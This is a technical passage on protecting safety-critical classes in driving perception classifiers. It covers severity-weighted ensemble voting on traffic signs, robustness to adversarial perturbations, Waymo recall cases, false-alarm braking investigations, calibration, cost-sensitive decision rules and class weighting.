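The team trained three neural networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and combined their predictions by voting. In a majority vote, each network predicts one class, and a class needs two of the three votes to win. If all three disagree, the system uses AlexNet's prediction. A simple soft vote adds the networks' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest total. A weighted soft vote first multiplies each network's probabilities by a weight.

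To set the weights, the team split the 12,630 German test images in half and measured each network's risk on one half. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its risk: 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet. For comparison, the team prompted the language model GPT-4o to generate weights from the severity ratings and the confusion matrices. These weights were more even, ranging from 0.206 to 0.419.

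The table gives the results on the other 6,315 images. The last column is the total score, counting 10 points for each severe error (level 2) and 1 for each minor error (level 1).

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 605 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 262 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 197 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 226 |
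| Simple soft vote | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 187 |
| Soft vote, GPT-4o's weights | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 172 |
| Soft vote, risk-based weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 134 |

The table leaves out two of the paper's results, both from weighted votes in which each network outputs a single class. The vote with GPT-4o's weights made 15 severe and 42 minor errors. With the risk-based weights, EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, so the vote must always match its answer. But the paper lists 97.13% accuracy and 16 severe errors for this vote, and 98.13% and 17 for EfficientNetB0 alone, so at least one of these sets of figures must be wrong.

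The soft vote with GPT-4o's weights was the most accurate system. The soft vote with risk-based weights made more errors overall, but fewer severe and fewer minor ones, and more of its errors were rated harmless.

Whether the simple soft vote is safer than EfficientNetB0 depends on the scores. The vote made three fewer severe errors and 20 more minor ones. If a severe error counts $s$ times as much as a minor one, the vote has the lower risk when

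$$14s + 47 < 17s + 27, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > \tfrac{20}{3} \approx 6.7$$

With the team's score of 10, the vote has 187 points and the network 197. A score of 5 would reverse the ranking, giving the vote 117 points and the network 112. The team chose 10 so that severe errors would weigh more heavily, but doesn't explain why it chose 10 rather than 5 or 100. Even 10 seems low if a level 2 error can kill someone and a level 1 error is unlikely to cause any accident.

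The attack experiments used a new random split of the same images into two halves. On the new evaluation half, EfficientNetB0 made 16 severe and 25 minor errors, and the simple soft vote made 15 and 52. The vote made one fewer severe error but 27 more minor ones, so it would be safer only if a severe error counted more than 27 times as much as a minor one. With the score of 10, EfficientNetB0 was safer, so changing the random split was enough to reverse the earlier result.

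The soft vote with risk-based weights looks more reliable. On the first split it made fewer errors of both kinds than EfficientNetB0, so it was safer whatever score each kind is given. On the second it made 14 severe and 28 minor errors, which is better than EfficientNetB0 if a severe error counts more than 1.5 times as much as a minor one. But its advantage in severe errors shrank from six to two, and with so few errors either difference could be partly luck.

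The safety score makes such differences look smaller than they are. On the first split, the weighted soft vote had about a third less risk than EfficientNetB0, but its safety score was only slightly higher, at 97.9% compared with 97.0%. The score is only a rescaled risk, although it looks like a probability of being safe.

### The same signs under attack

The team also tested the network against *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the whole image in a single step, in the direction that most increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps (ten in these tests) and recalculates the direction after each. The team limited the change in each pixel value to 0.03 in one series of tests and 0.05 in another.

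FGSM did little damage. Even with the larger change, it lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on the German signs only from 98.16% to 96.77%, though severe errors rose from 16 to 25. PGD did far more damage, as the results for the smaller change show.

| System under PGD (German signs) | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.90% | 539 | 2,053 |
| VGG16 | 56.77% | 195 | 1,522 |
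| EfficientNetB0 | 55.47% | 118 | 1,497 |
| Majority vote | 61.74% | 338 | 1,646 |
| Simple soft vote | 61.85% | 66 | 1,345 |
| Soft vote, risk-based weights | 62.20% | 48 | 1,308 |

All three votes had an accuracy of about 62%, but the majority vote made seven times as many severe errors as the weighted soft vote. The majority vote's tie-breaking rule may explain much of the difference. The networks probably disagree more often under attack, and the majority vote then falls back on AlexNet, the network with by far the highest number of severe errors. Falling back on EfficientNetB0 would have been more sensible.

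On the Arabic signs, simple voting didn't always reduce severe errors. Under the same attack, VGG16 alone made 26, the simple soft vote made 38 and the majority vote made 43, although both votes were more accurate than VGG16. The weighted soft vote made 15.

These results may make voting look safer than it is, because the paper doesn't state which network the attacks on the votes targeted. If they targeted a single network, an attack on the combined vote could probably do more damage. Either way, every system made several times as many severe errors on the German signs under attack, so the number of severe errors on ordinary images is a poor guide to how many an attacker could cause.

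### Pairs that a network tends to confuse

Severity ratings identify the confusions that would do harm, but not the ones a particular network is likely to make. *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, 2021) proposed finding the likely ones without a test set, by looking for pairs of classes that a trained network treats as similar.

Their network sorted the same 43 German signs. For each image, it computed 43 raw scores, one per class, before turning them into probabilities. The team collected these scores for all training images of a class and described them by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the scores spread and vary together. They then measured the distance between each pair of classes $a$ and $b$ with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is small when two distributions overlap a lot:

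$$d_{ab} = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_a-\mu_b)^{T}\,\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_a|\,|\Sigma_b|}}, \qquad \bar\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b)$$

The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the two distributions differ more in shape. The network's vulnerability to a confusion is $v_{ab} = 1 - d_{ab}/d_{max}$, where $d_{max}$ is the largest distance between any two classes. The quarter of confusions with the highest values counted as high vulnerability, and the quarter with the lowest values counted as low.

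The network made 388 errors on 10,000 test images. Of these, 284 (73%) were high-vulnerability confusions and one was a low-vulnerability confusion. If errors were spread evenly across all confusions, the high-vulnerability quarter would contain about 97. The high-vulnerability share stayed between 72% and 76% when the team blurred the images, changed the brightness or contrast, or added noise. This is decent evidence that the measure finds the likely confusions, although it comes from one network and one set of signs.

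The likely confusions were also the hardest to catch. The team added classifiers for a sign's shape, colours and type, and withheld the label whenever these classifiers' outputs conflicted with the first network's. This caught 97 of the 103 moderate-vulnerability errors (94%) but only 225 of the 284 high-vulnerability errors (79%).

Agarwal and colleagues call the likely confusions "critical", but their measure doesn't account for harm. It also doesn't distinguish between the two directions of a confusion, since $d_{ab}$ equals $d_{ba}$. It gives the same value to a pedestrian predicted as background and to background predicted as a pedestrian, although the hazard analysis assigned these errors levels D and A, respectively.

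Their own test images show that a likely confusion is not necessarily a harmful one. When the network misread a danger sign, it usually took it for another danger sign, because all of them are triangles with a red border. Most of these confusions are harmless according to the Tsukuba team's ratings. An engineer with only the list of likely confusions might spend months separating "school crossing" from "cyclists crossing", even though both signs mean that the car should be careful.

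A list of harmful confusions doesn't show which ones are likely. A network may seldom confuse a stop sign with a speed limit of 60, because they differ in shape and colour, whereas the limits of 30 and 80 differ by a single digit. Both confusions are severe, but the one between speed limits probably needs more training images, while the other may need only a test to confirm that it is rare. A list of likely confusions helps engineers divide the work, but it isn't a reason to remove any harmful confusion from the first list, since an attack can cause errors that ordinary images don't.

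### What Waymo's recalls add

Neither list can include an object or situation that nobody thought of. Some of these become known only on the road, and recalls are one of the few public records of them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, and hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

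1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the car's map showed no hard road edge in front of it.
2. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep clear.

The report doesn't explain how the software computes the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, a low score for a solid pole would have much the same effect as predicting "background". The error was harmless wherever a road edge marked on the map, or another object, kept the car away from the pole, so a hazard analysis that assumed a complete map could have dismissed the error. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

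NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), summarizes all this only as a system that "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object". Engineers who want to learn from a recall need the manufacturer's longer account.

A year later, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection, but doesn't give the number for each cause. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) quotes NHTSA officials as saying that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Obstacles such as a thin chain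 across a driveway are easy to leave out of a class list.

In several later cases, the software identified the object correctly but the car then responded wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

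Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns a car that detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but didn't stop. A perfect classifier would not have prevented this incident or the school bus incidents. Engineers can find such problems in advance if their hazard analysis also covers what the car does after each correct label.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that cars entered freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in six events. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's updated software was meant to recognise the zones better and give them higher priority.

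Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about the company's filings of November 2026. The last three entries came after Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive. California barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the US, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

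Waymo filed a second recall on the same day. A Waymo car had stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once they had gone by, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong explains that the software didn't keep the officer's signal in force while the officer was out of sight. As in the Tempe crash, the system lost information it had already gathered. The two recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

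These recalls come from one company, Waymo, and cover only problems that it noticed or others reported. They include no error rates and can't show how its cars compare with human drivers. They are still useful to anyone listing critical confusions, because chains, cones, flood water and hand signals are easy to overlook at a desk.

A remedy for a known hazard can also fail. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school bus recall because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo installed the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

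## Why equal treatment of classes can fall short

A list of critical confusions isn't yet a reason to treat some classes more strictly than others. The engineers of the braking car could still train and test their classifier in the usual way, count every error the same, and try to make it better at everything. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. Confusions differ greatly in the harm they do.
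2. A classifier that does well on average can still do badly on a safety-critical class.
3. Protecting a class costs accuracy, availability or money, so engineers can't protect every class in full.
4. The rest of the system doesn't reliably undo a wrong label.

The argument depends on all four premises. If all confusions did similar harm, there would be no reason to favour any class. If a good average guaranteed good results on every class, ordinary training would be enough. If protection had no drawbacks, every class could have it. If later software always caught the error, engineers would not need to change the classifier.

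### How much the harm differs

About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, more than half of them vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists (Brown, Berrio Perez et al., 2025, *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users*). Most people would agree that overlooking a vulnerable road user is worse than braking for a hedge, but it's less obvious that the difference is due to the class.

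Most pedestrians that a classifier misses come to no harm, because they are on the sidewalk or far away. Suppose one in fifty is in the car's path. The value of 100 for a missed pedestrian in the invented cost matrix would then be the average of 5,000 for that person and 0 for each of the other 49. The difference between 5,000 and 0 is far larger than the difference between a missed pedestrian (100) and a missed car (20), so an object's situation matters more than its class.

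It makes sense to let the treatment depend on both the class and the situation. If the car can measure distance, it could require strong evidence for "background" only within its braking distance and so avoid many needless stops. The class still matters within that distance, because a collision usually injures a cyclist more than someone in a car. Engineers also have to choose the training images before the car meets any particular situation, so they need some average over situations.

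Someone also has to decide how much worse one error is than another. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) multiply a detector's score by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. They chose 0 because they consider a fatal collision unacceptable, and kept the other factors mild so that the score wouldn't fall too fast. On this scale, a risk of serious injury lowers the score twice as much as a risk of minor injury. The Tsukuba team counted a severe traffic sign error as ten times as bad as a minor one. The right ratio can't be measured, because it depends on what people are willing to give up to prevent an injury.

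Equal treatment also makes this value judgement, by setting every ratio to 1, which few people would defend if they saw it written down. It seems better to record who chose the numbers and why, and to check whether a different choice would change the decision. The manufacturer shouldn't choose alone, because it benefits from a car that rarely stops, while people outside the car bear much of the risk. For example, Uber made such a judgement when it delayed emergency braking by one second, and the woman crossing the road in Tempe had no say in it.

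### What an average can hide

Standard training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all training examples. If class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the examples and has an average error of $L_k$, the total is

$$L = \sum_k p_k L_k$$

An improvement on a class therefore counts in proportion to how common it is. Brown and colleagues combined three sets of street images whose non-thermal training photos show 817,058 cars, 129,825 pedestrians, 4,839 motorcycles and 41 scooters. Reducing the average error on cars lowers the total error as much as a reduction almost 20,000 times as large on scooters.

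Test results can also hide poor performance on a class. Volk and colleagues give an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. In one street scene, a detector found five of the nine objects and reported nothing that wasn't there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 55.6%. Two of the four missed objects were far enough away not to matter. Another was a cyclist, and the team judged that a collision with the cyclist would probably be fatal, so the detector's safety score was 0.

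The team raised the speeds in the scene to create a possible collision, so the example illustrates the score but doesn't show how often detectors make such errors. A recall of 55.6% would also worry any engineer, but it would have been the same if the detector had found the cyclist and missed something harmless instead.

The same paper compares two detectors on longer KITTI recordings. Faster R-CNN and RRC both had a recall of 0.73, but their safety scores were 0.46 and 0.69. The score also penalises false detections, and Faster R-CNN made many more of them, with a precision of 0.58 compared with 0.86. Under the paper's formulas, that alone could explain about 0.2 of the 0.23 difference, so the comparison is weak evidence that equal recall can hide unequal danger. The paper appeared in December 2025 but seems to describe work from about 2020, so newer detectors might do better.

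Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence from a larger and newer test in *ROD-Dataset*. They published images of 25 kinds of obstacle for software that could warn blind or distracted pedestrians, and tested six small detectors on 2,372 objects. The reported recall is a plain average of the 25 class recalls, so people and cars can't dominate it, although the researchers warned that frequent classes dominate the average. They based this warning on people and cars making up 36.2% of the test objects, but that is the two classes' share of the whole dataset. Their share of the test set is 23.9% (567 objects).

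The average still hides a lot. The table shows three of the six detectors.

| Recall | YOLOv8n | YOLO26n | YOLO12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 classes | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Person | 0.819 | 0.787 | 0.859 |
| Car | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Truck | 0.801 | 0.837 | 0.860 |
| Bus | 0.818 | 0.837 | 0.764 |
| Motorcycle | 0.761 | 0.730 | 0.784 |
| Fire hydrant | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Traffic barrel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

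Cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles can all run over a pedestrian, and their recall was below the average in all six detectors. Fire hydrants and traffic barrels, which don't move, helped raise the average. YOLO12n had the highest average recall but missed about 13 of the 55 buses, while YOLO26n missed 9.

Rarity doesn't explain this pattern. People and cars had more training examples than any other class (7,609 and 4,328), while fire hydrants had only 205. Zandi and colleagues suggest that hydrants are easy because they all look alike. All the hydrants also come from the team's own photographs, so the test hydrants may closely resemble the training ones.

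The average can also lead to a questionable choice of detector. The team recommends YOLO26n if recall matters most but speed is limited. However, YOLOv8n is slightly faster, at 12.5 milliseconds per image compared with 12.9, and it missed fewer of the 320 people, about 58 compared with 68. YOLOv8n missed a few more cars, trucks and buses, so the better choice depends on how serious each kind of miss is. Differences this small may be partly due to chance.

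Brown and colleagues tested whether removing common classes from the training data helps the rare ones. They trained a detector on 4,000 images with three different class lists. Average recall was 0.440 with all the classes, 0.462 with seven, and 0.258 with only the four vulnerable classes (pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle and scooter). The seven-class and four-class detectors had the same number of examples of the vulnerable classes, including 4,880 pedestrians and 176 motorcycles. The four-class detector lacked only the cars, trucks and buses, but the team attributes its lower recall to a shortage of training examples.

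Leaving easy classes out of an average lowers it even if the detector is no worse at the rest. The validation images contained no scooters, so the two averages probably cover six classes and three. If recall for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles averaged 0.258 in both cases, an average of 0.666 for cars, trucks and buses would fully explain the seven-class result:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.258 + 3 \times 0.666}{6} = 0.462$$

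The paper doesn't report recall for each class, so this is only a possibility. If it's right, a detector with an average recall of 0.462 was missing about three quarters of the vulnerable road users, averaged over the three classes. Any of these detectors could also have missed every scooter without affecting its score. Giving rare classes more weight in training raised the seven-class average only slightly, to 0.480. (The paper's text describes a rise from 0.300, but that number seems to come from the wrong column of a table.)

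### Groups within a class

A class average, like an overall average, can hide a high error rate in one group. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing software for automatic trains, Wiesbrock (2026) describes a system that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. The system would meet the limit as long as people with dark skin made up less than about half of the cases, even though it would be 200 times as likely to miss them. Wiesbrock therefore wants engineers to show that the system meets the limit for each group.

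The differences measured in real detectors are much smaller. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. It also cites findings that the miss rate is 1.19% higher for women than for men, and that precision in poor light is 2.8% lower for people with darker skin.

Their own study ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They used each person's marked joint positions to sort people by posture, then compared miss rates. The detectors tended to do worse on people who had straight arms, had their legs together or were seen from the side. People standing still usually have their legs together. People crossing in front of the car are usually seen from the side, so the detectors were worse at finding a group that is more likely than most to be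 in the car's way.

Protecting the pedestrian class as a whole might not help these people. A team could reach its pedestrian recall target by finding more people who face the camera, because they are easier to detect. Engineers can fix this by setting the same minimum recall for each group they have reason to worry about, but every extra group needs enough test images of its own. Age and skin tone are also harder to label than posture, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues could calculate automatically.

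### What protection costs

Some improvements help every class. Among the eight pedestrian detectors, Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups. At a 50% confidence threshold, it missed about 8% of pedestrians, while another detector, ALFNet, missed 44%. Given such a choice, an engineer should take the better detector before arguing about which class deserves protection. But 8% is still a lot of pedestrians, and further gains usually require a trade-off. In the obstacle test, YOLO12n's recall was 1.3 percentage points higher than YOLO26n's, but it took about 30% longer per image.

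Other kinds of protection help one class but make errors on another more likely. A classifier's scores add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. Suppose the engineers double the pedestrian score and then rescale the scores to add up to 1 again. The image of the person in a dark coat, with 0.45 for background and 0.38 for pedestrian, now gets 0.33 for background and 0.55 for pedestrian, and the car brakes. But a cyclist with scores of 0.45 for cyclist and 0.38 for pedestrian is now also classified as a pedestrian, and the car may underestimate how fast they will move.

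Engineers can't solve this problem by being strict about every class. If they required a score of at least 0.9 before assigning any label, the dusk image would get no label at all. The car would have to slow down for every such image, and a train that stopped whenever no label scored high enough might hardly run. Greater safety doesn't always reduce accuracy much, though. In the Tsukuba team's first test, the safest vote was only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate one.

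Regulators already set different requirements for different classes, and not always in order of harm. The US rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires new cars to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 145 km/h, but for a pedestrian only up to 73 km/h. A pedestrian is even less likely to survive a collision above 73 km/h, so cost and technical difficulty probably influenced the limits. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the deadline is September 2029, but that litigation and a government freeze have left it unclear whether the rule will take effect.

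### Injuries from false alarms

Needless braking can injure people too, and the US rule also includes two tests for it. NHTSA has opened several investigations into the problem. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler trucks that may misidentify an object and stop unexpectedly. Two files are titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, one on two Honda models and the other on the Volkswagen Atlas. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) concerns Teslas that slowed down for no visible reason while using cruise control or Autopilot, systems separate from their emergency braking.

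| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash | Reports of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |

One of the Daimler reports involves a fatality. The reports are allegations, and opening an investigation doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by five miles per hour.

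The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed that investigation in June 2026 because it saw little danger to drivers, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. The same kind of false alarm can evidently be harmless in one system and cause crashes in another. None of these files compares the crashes with the number that automatic braking prevented, so they don't show whether a more cautious system would be safer overall.

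The two invented cameras show how much the answer can depend on the surroundings. Camera B finds more pedestrians than camera A but causes 120 cases of needless or badly timed braking, compared with 70. If each case has a cost of $f$ instead of 1, the total costs are

$$\text{A: } 7{,}430 + 70f \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 2{,}450 + 120f$$

Camera B is better as long as $f$ is below 99.6, so camera A would be better only if needless braking were almost as bad as failing to react to a person. But this result depends on how common pedestrians and cyclists are, and they appear in 3% of the test images. With a tenth as many of them and the same error rates, the totals become 1,643 + 70$f$ for camera A and 1,505 + 120$f$ for camera B, and camera B is better only if $f$ is below about 2.8. On a motorway, where people on foot are rare and following vehicles are fast, camera A could well be safer, even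 though it is less sensitive.

Camera B also mislabels 70 cars as background, 20 more than camera A. Engineers who looked only at pedestrian recall wouldn't notice this. They can therefore justify treating one class more strictly only if they also check that the other critical confusions stay within their own limits.

### Can the rest of the system undo the error?

If a car's braking software receives the label "background" for a pedestrian, it has no object to re-examine, though the next image might be classified correctly. Camera A misses 40% of pedestrians, and its errors are far from independent, because the dark coat and the poor light are the same in every image. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row would be $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. Uber's software had 5.6 seconds of observations of the woman in Tempe and never labelled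 her as a pedestrian.

Later parts of a system correct many errors, as when Tesla's drivers overrode needless slowdowns, but they can be missing when needed. Uber had switched off Volvo's braking system, a backup that avoided the Tempe collision in most simulations. Waymo's map lacked the road edge that would have kept its car away from the pole in Phoenix.

Whether later parts reliably undo a wrong label therefore depends on the system, and engineers have to check this for each confusion. If they can show that a later part always prevents the injury, the confusion isn't critical in that system and the classifier needs no special protection against it. They then have to make sure that nobody removes or disables that part.

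### Why integrity levels don't transfer directly

Safety engineers have long accepted unequal treatment in the form of integrity levels. The hazard analysis of the braking car applied this idea to a classifier by giving each critical confusion its own level. However, integrity levels are only partly comparable to unequal treatment of classes.

In ordinary software, engineers can often put the most safety-critical function into a separate program, develop it under stricter rules, and keep less important programs from interfering with it. They can't do this with the classes of a single neural network. The network turns an image into internal features and computes the scores of all classes from them, so the classes share the weights that produce those features. Training on more images of pedestrians changes these shared weights, so it can also change which cars and hedges the network recognises.

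Engineers also can't repair one class the way they would fix a bug. Wiesbrock points out that they can't find the place in the code that caused a network's error, because nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. They can retrain the network until it labels a missed pedestrian correctly, but they need new tests to find out what else has changed. If even one confusion has level D, they therefore have to develop the whole network to that level and retest every critical confusion after each change.

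A separate network for pedestrians would restore some of the independence that integrity levels rely on. It would need its own computing time and training, and a dirty lens could still make both networks fail if they shared a camera.

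## Limiting how often a safety-critical class is missed

Engineers can't develop one class of a network separately from the rest, but they can change how the classifier turns its scores into a label, or how much each class counts in training. Either way, they have to decide how far to favour the safety-critical class. They can choose how heavily to weight a miss relative to a false alarm, then minimise the weighted total of the two. Or they can limit the share of the class that is missed and accept however many false alarms result.

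### The label with the least expected cost

Suppose a classifier gives each class $i$ a probability $p_i$ for the current image, and the cost matrix has a cost $c_{ij}$ for labelling class $i$ as class $j$. The expected cost of label $j$ is then

$$\sum_i p_i\,c_{ij}$$

The label given to one image doesn't affect the cost of labeling any other, so a classifier minimizes its average cost by choosing the label with the lowest expected cost for each image. Tian and Feng (2021) prove in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* that no other rule has a lower expected cost, provided the probabilities are correct.

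Take a simpler car that only decides whether to brake for a pedestrian. A miss costs 100, needless braking costs 4, and the classifier puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.08. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.08 × 100 = 8 and braking has one of 0.92 × 4 = 3.68, so the car should brake, even though there is probably nobody there. In general, braking is cheaper when

$$4(1-p) < 100p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{4}{104} \approx 0.038$$

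At exactly that probability, 25 of every 26 stops would be needless. Anyone who finds that unreasonable disagrees with the assumption that one miss is as bad as 25 needless stops.

The same rule works with the full cost matrix. The image of the person in a dark coat had scores of 0.45 for background, 0.38 for pedestrian, 0.10 for cyclist and 0.07 for car. With the costs used for cameras A and B, the expected cost is 49.4 for the label "background", 10.05 for "car", 2.42 for "cyclist" and 1.02 for "pedestrian". The classifier therefore outputs "pedestrian", the label with the lowest expected cost, and the car brakes.

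The least-cost rule is more precise than doubling the pedestrian score, which also turns some cyclists into pedestrians. Confusing the two has a cost of 5 in either direction, so the rule always ranks the more probable of these two labels higher. Most of the extra errors occur in the background class instead, because the car now brakes for many hedges that look slightly like people.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

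A network's scores add up to 1, but they aren't necessarily correct probabilities. They are *calibrated* if, for example, 8% of the images with a pedestrian score of 0.08 show a pedestrian.

Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 images a pedestrian score of 0.02, but 8% of them show a pedestrian. The score is below the braking threshold of 0.038, so the car never brakes. It misses the pedestrians in 800 images, for a total loss of 800 × 100 = 80,000. Braking every time would have given a loss of 9,200 × 4 = 36,800. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because "no pedestrian" is the more probable answer whether the probability of a pedestrian is 2% or 8%.

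Engineers can correct the scores with labelled images that weren't used in training. They group the images by score and adjust each group's scores to match the share of its images that show a pedestrian. Low scores need the most care, because the braking threshold is among them, and correcting them takes many images. Among 1,000 images with a true pedestrian probability of 4%, the observed share will typically fall between about 2.8% and 5.2%, a range that includes the threshold.

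Scores can also be right on average but wrong for a group. For example, a fifth of the images with a score of 0.03 might have been taken at dusk and the rest in daylight. If 8% of the dusk images and 1.75% of the daylight images show a pedestrian, the overall share is 3%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though the car drives on at dusk when it should brake.

A change of surroundings has a similar effect. If pedestrians make up 4% of the images near a school instead of the usual 2%, but otherwise look the same, a score that would normally be correct at 0.03 should rise to about 0.06, and a car that still uses 0.03 won't brake when it should.

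### Favouring a class during training

Engineers can build the price into training instead. With *class weighting*, they multiply the training error on each pedestrian by a weight $w$. With *resampling*, they show the network each pedestrian image $w$ times as often, or leave out most of the other images. In the two-class case, a network that fits the reweighted data well turns a true probability $p$ into the score

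$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With a weight of 25, a probability of 1/26 becomes a score of 0.5, so picking the class with the higher score is equivalent to using the threshold of 0.038. The image with a pedestrian probability of 0.08 gets a score of 0.68.

These scores are no longer calibrated for real traffic, and an engineer who forgets this can apply the factor of 25 twice. If the network trained with a weight of 25 also uses the threshold of 0.038, the car brakes whenever the true probability is above 1/626, or 0.16%.

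A class weight is also cruder than a cost matrix. It multiplies the penalty for every misclassified pedestrian by the same factor, so it doesn't distinguish "pedestrian predicted as cyclist" from "pedestrian predicted as background". It may also have little effect on a large network that already fits its training images almost perfectly, because there is hardly any error left to multiply. Changing the decision rule after training is easier to undo and inspect. Weights and resampling make more sense if the network has not learned to recognise the rare class at all, because no threshold can recover information that the scores don't contain.

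### Raising the price until the misses stop

A large enough penalty for misses can stop a classifier from missing any safety-critical example in its training data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, trained a classifier to identify positions that obstacles make unsafe for a simulated robot arm. They used 5,792 labelled positions, about 1,565 of them unsafe, and raised the penalty weight for classifying an unsafe position as safe while keeping the weight for the opposite error at 1.

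| Cost weight | Unsafe labelled safe | Safe labelled unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 97.25% |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 96.96% |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 94.56% |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 93.32% |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 91.68% |

Removing the first 58 misses added only 75 false alarms, but removing the last one, by raising the weight from 5 to 6.92, added another 73. The arm then had to avoid about 9% of the safe positions, compared with 2% at the start.

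The zero is weak evidence about new positions because all these counts come from the training samples. Hu and colleagues calculated 6.92 as the lowest weight that puts every unsafe training sample on the unsafe side with a set margin, which guaranteed a zero. They prove that the classifier also labels the unsafe positions between the samples as unsafe, but only if each position is close enough to an unsafe training sample. The maximum distance depends on the margin and on how fast the classifier's output can change.

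Engineers might be able to check that condition in a flat workspace with evenly spread samples, but they can't for camera images, because nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look. A classifier that misses no pedestrians in its training images could still miss one in a dark coat.

### From a price to a ceiling

*Neyman-Pearson classification*, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, starts from the number of misses that people are willing to accept. With two classes, it looks for the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those that miss at most a share $\alpha$ of the safety-critical class:

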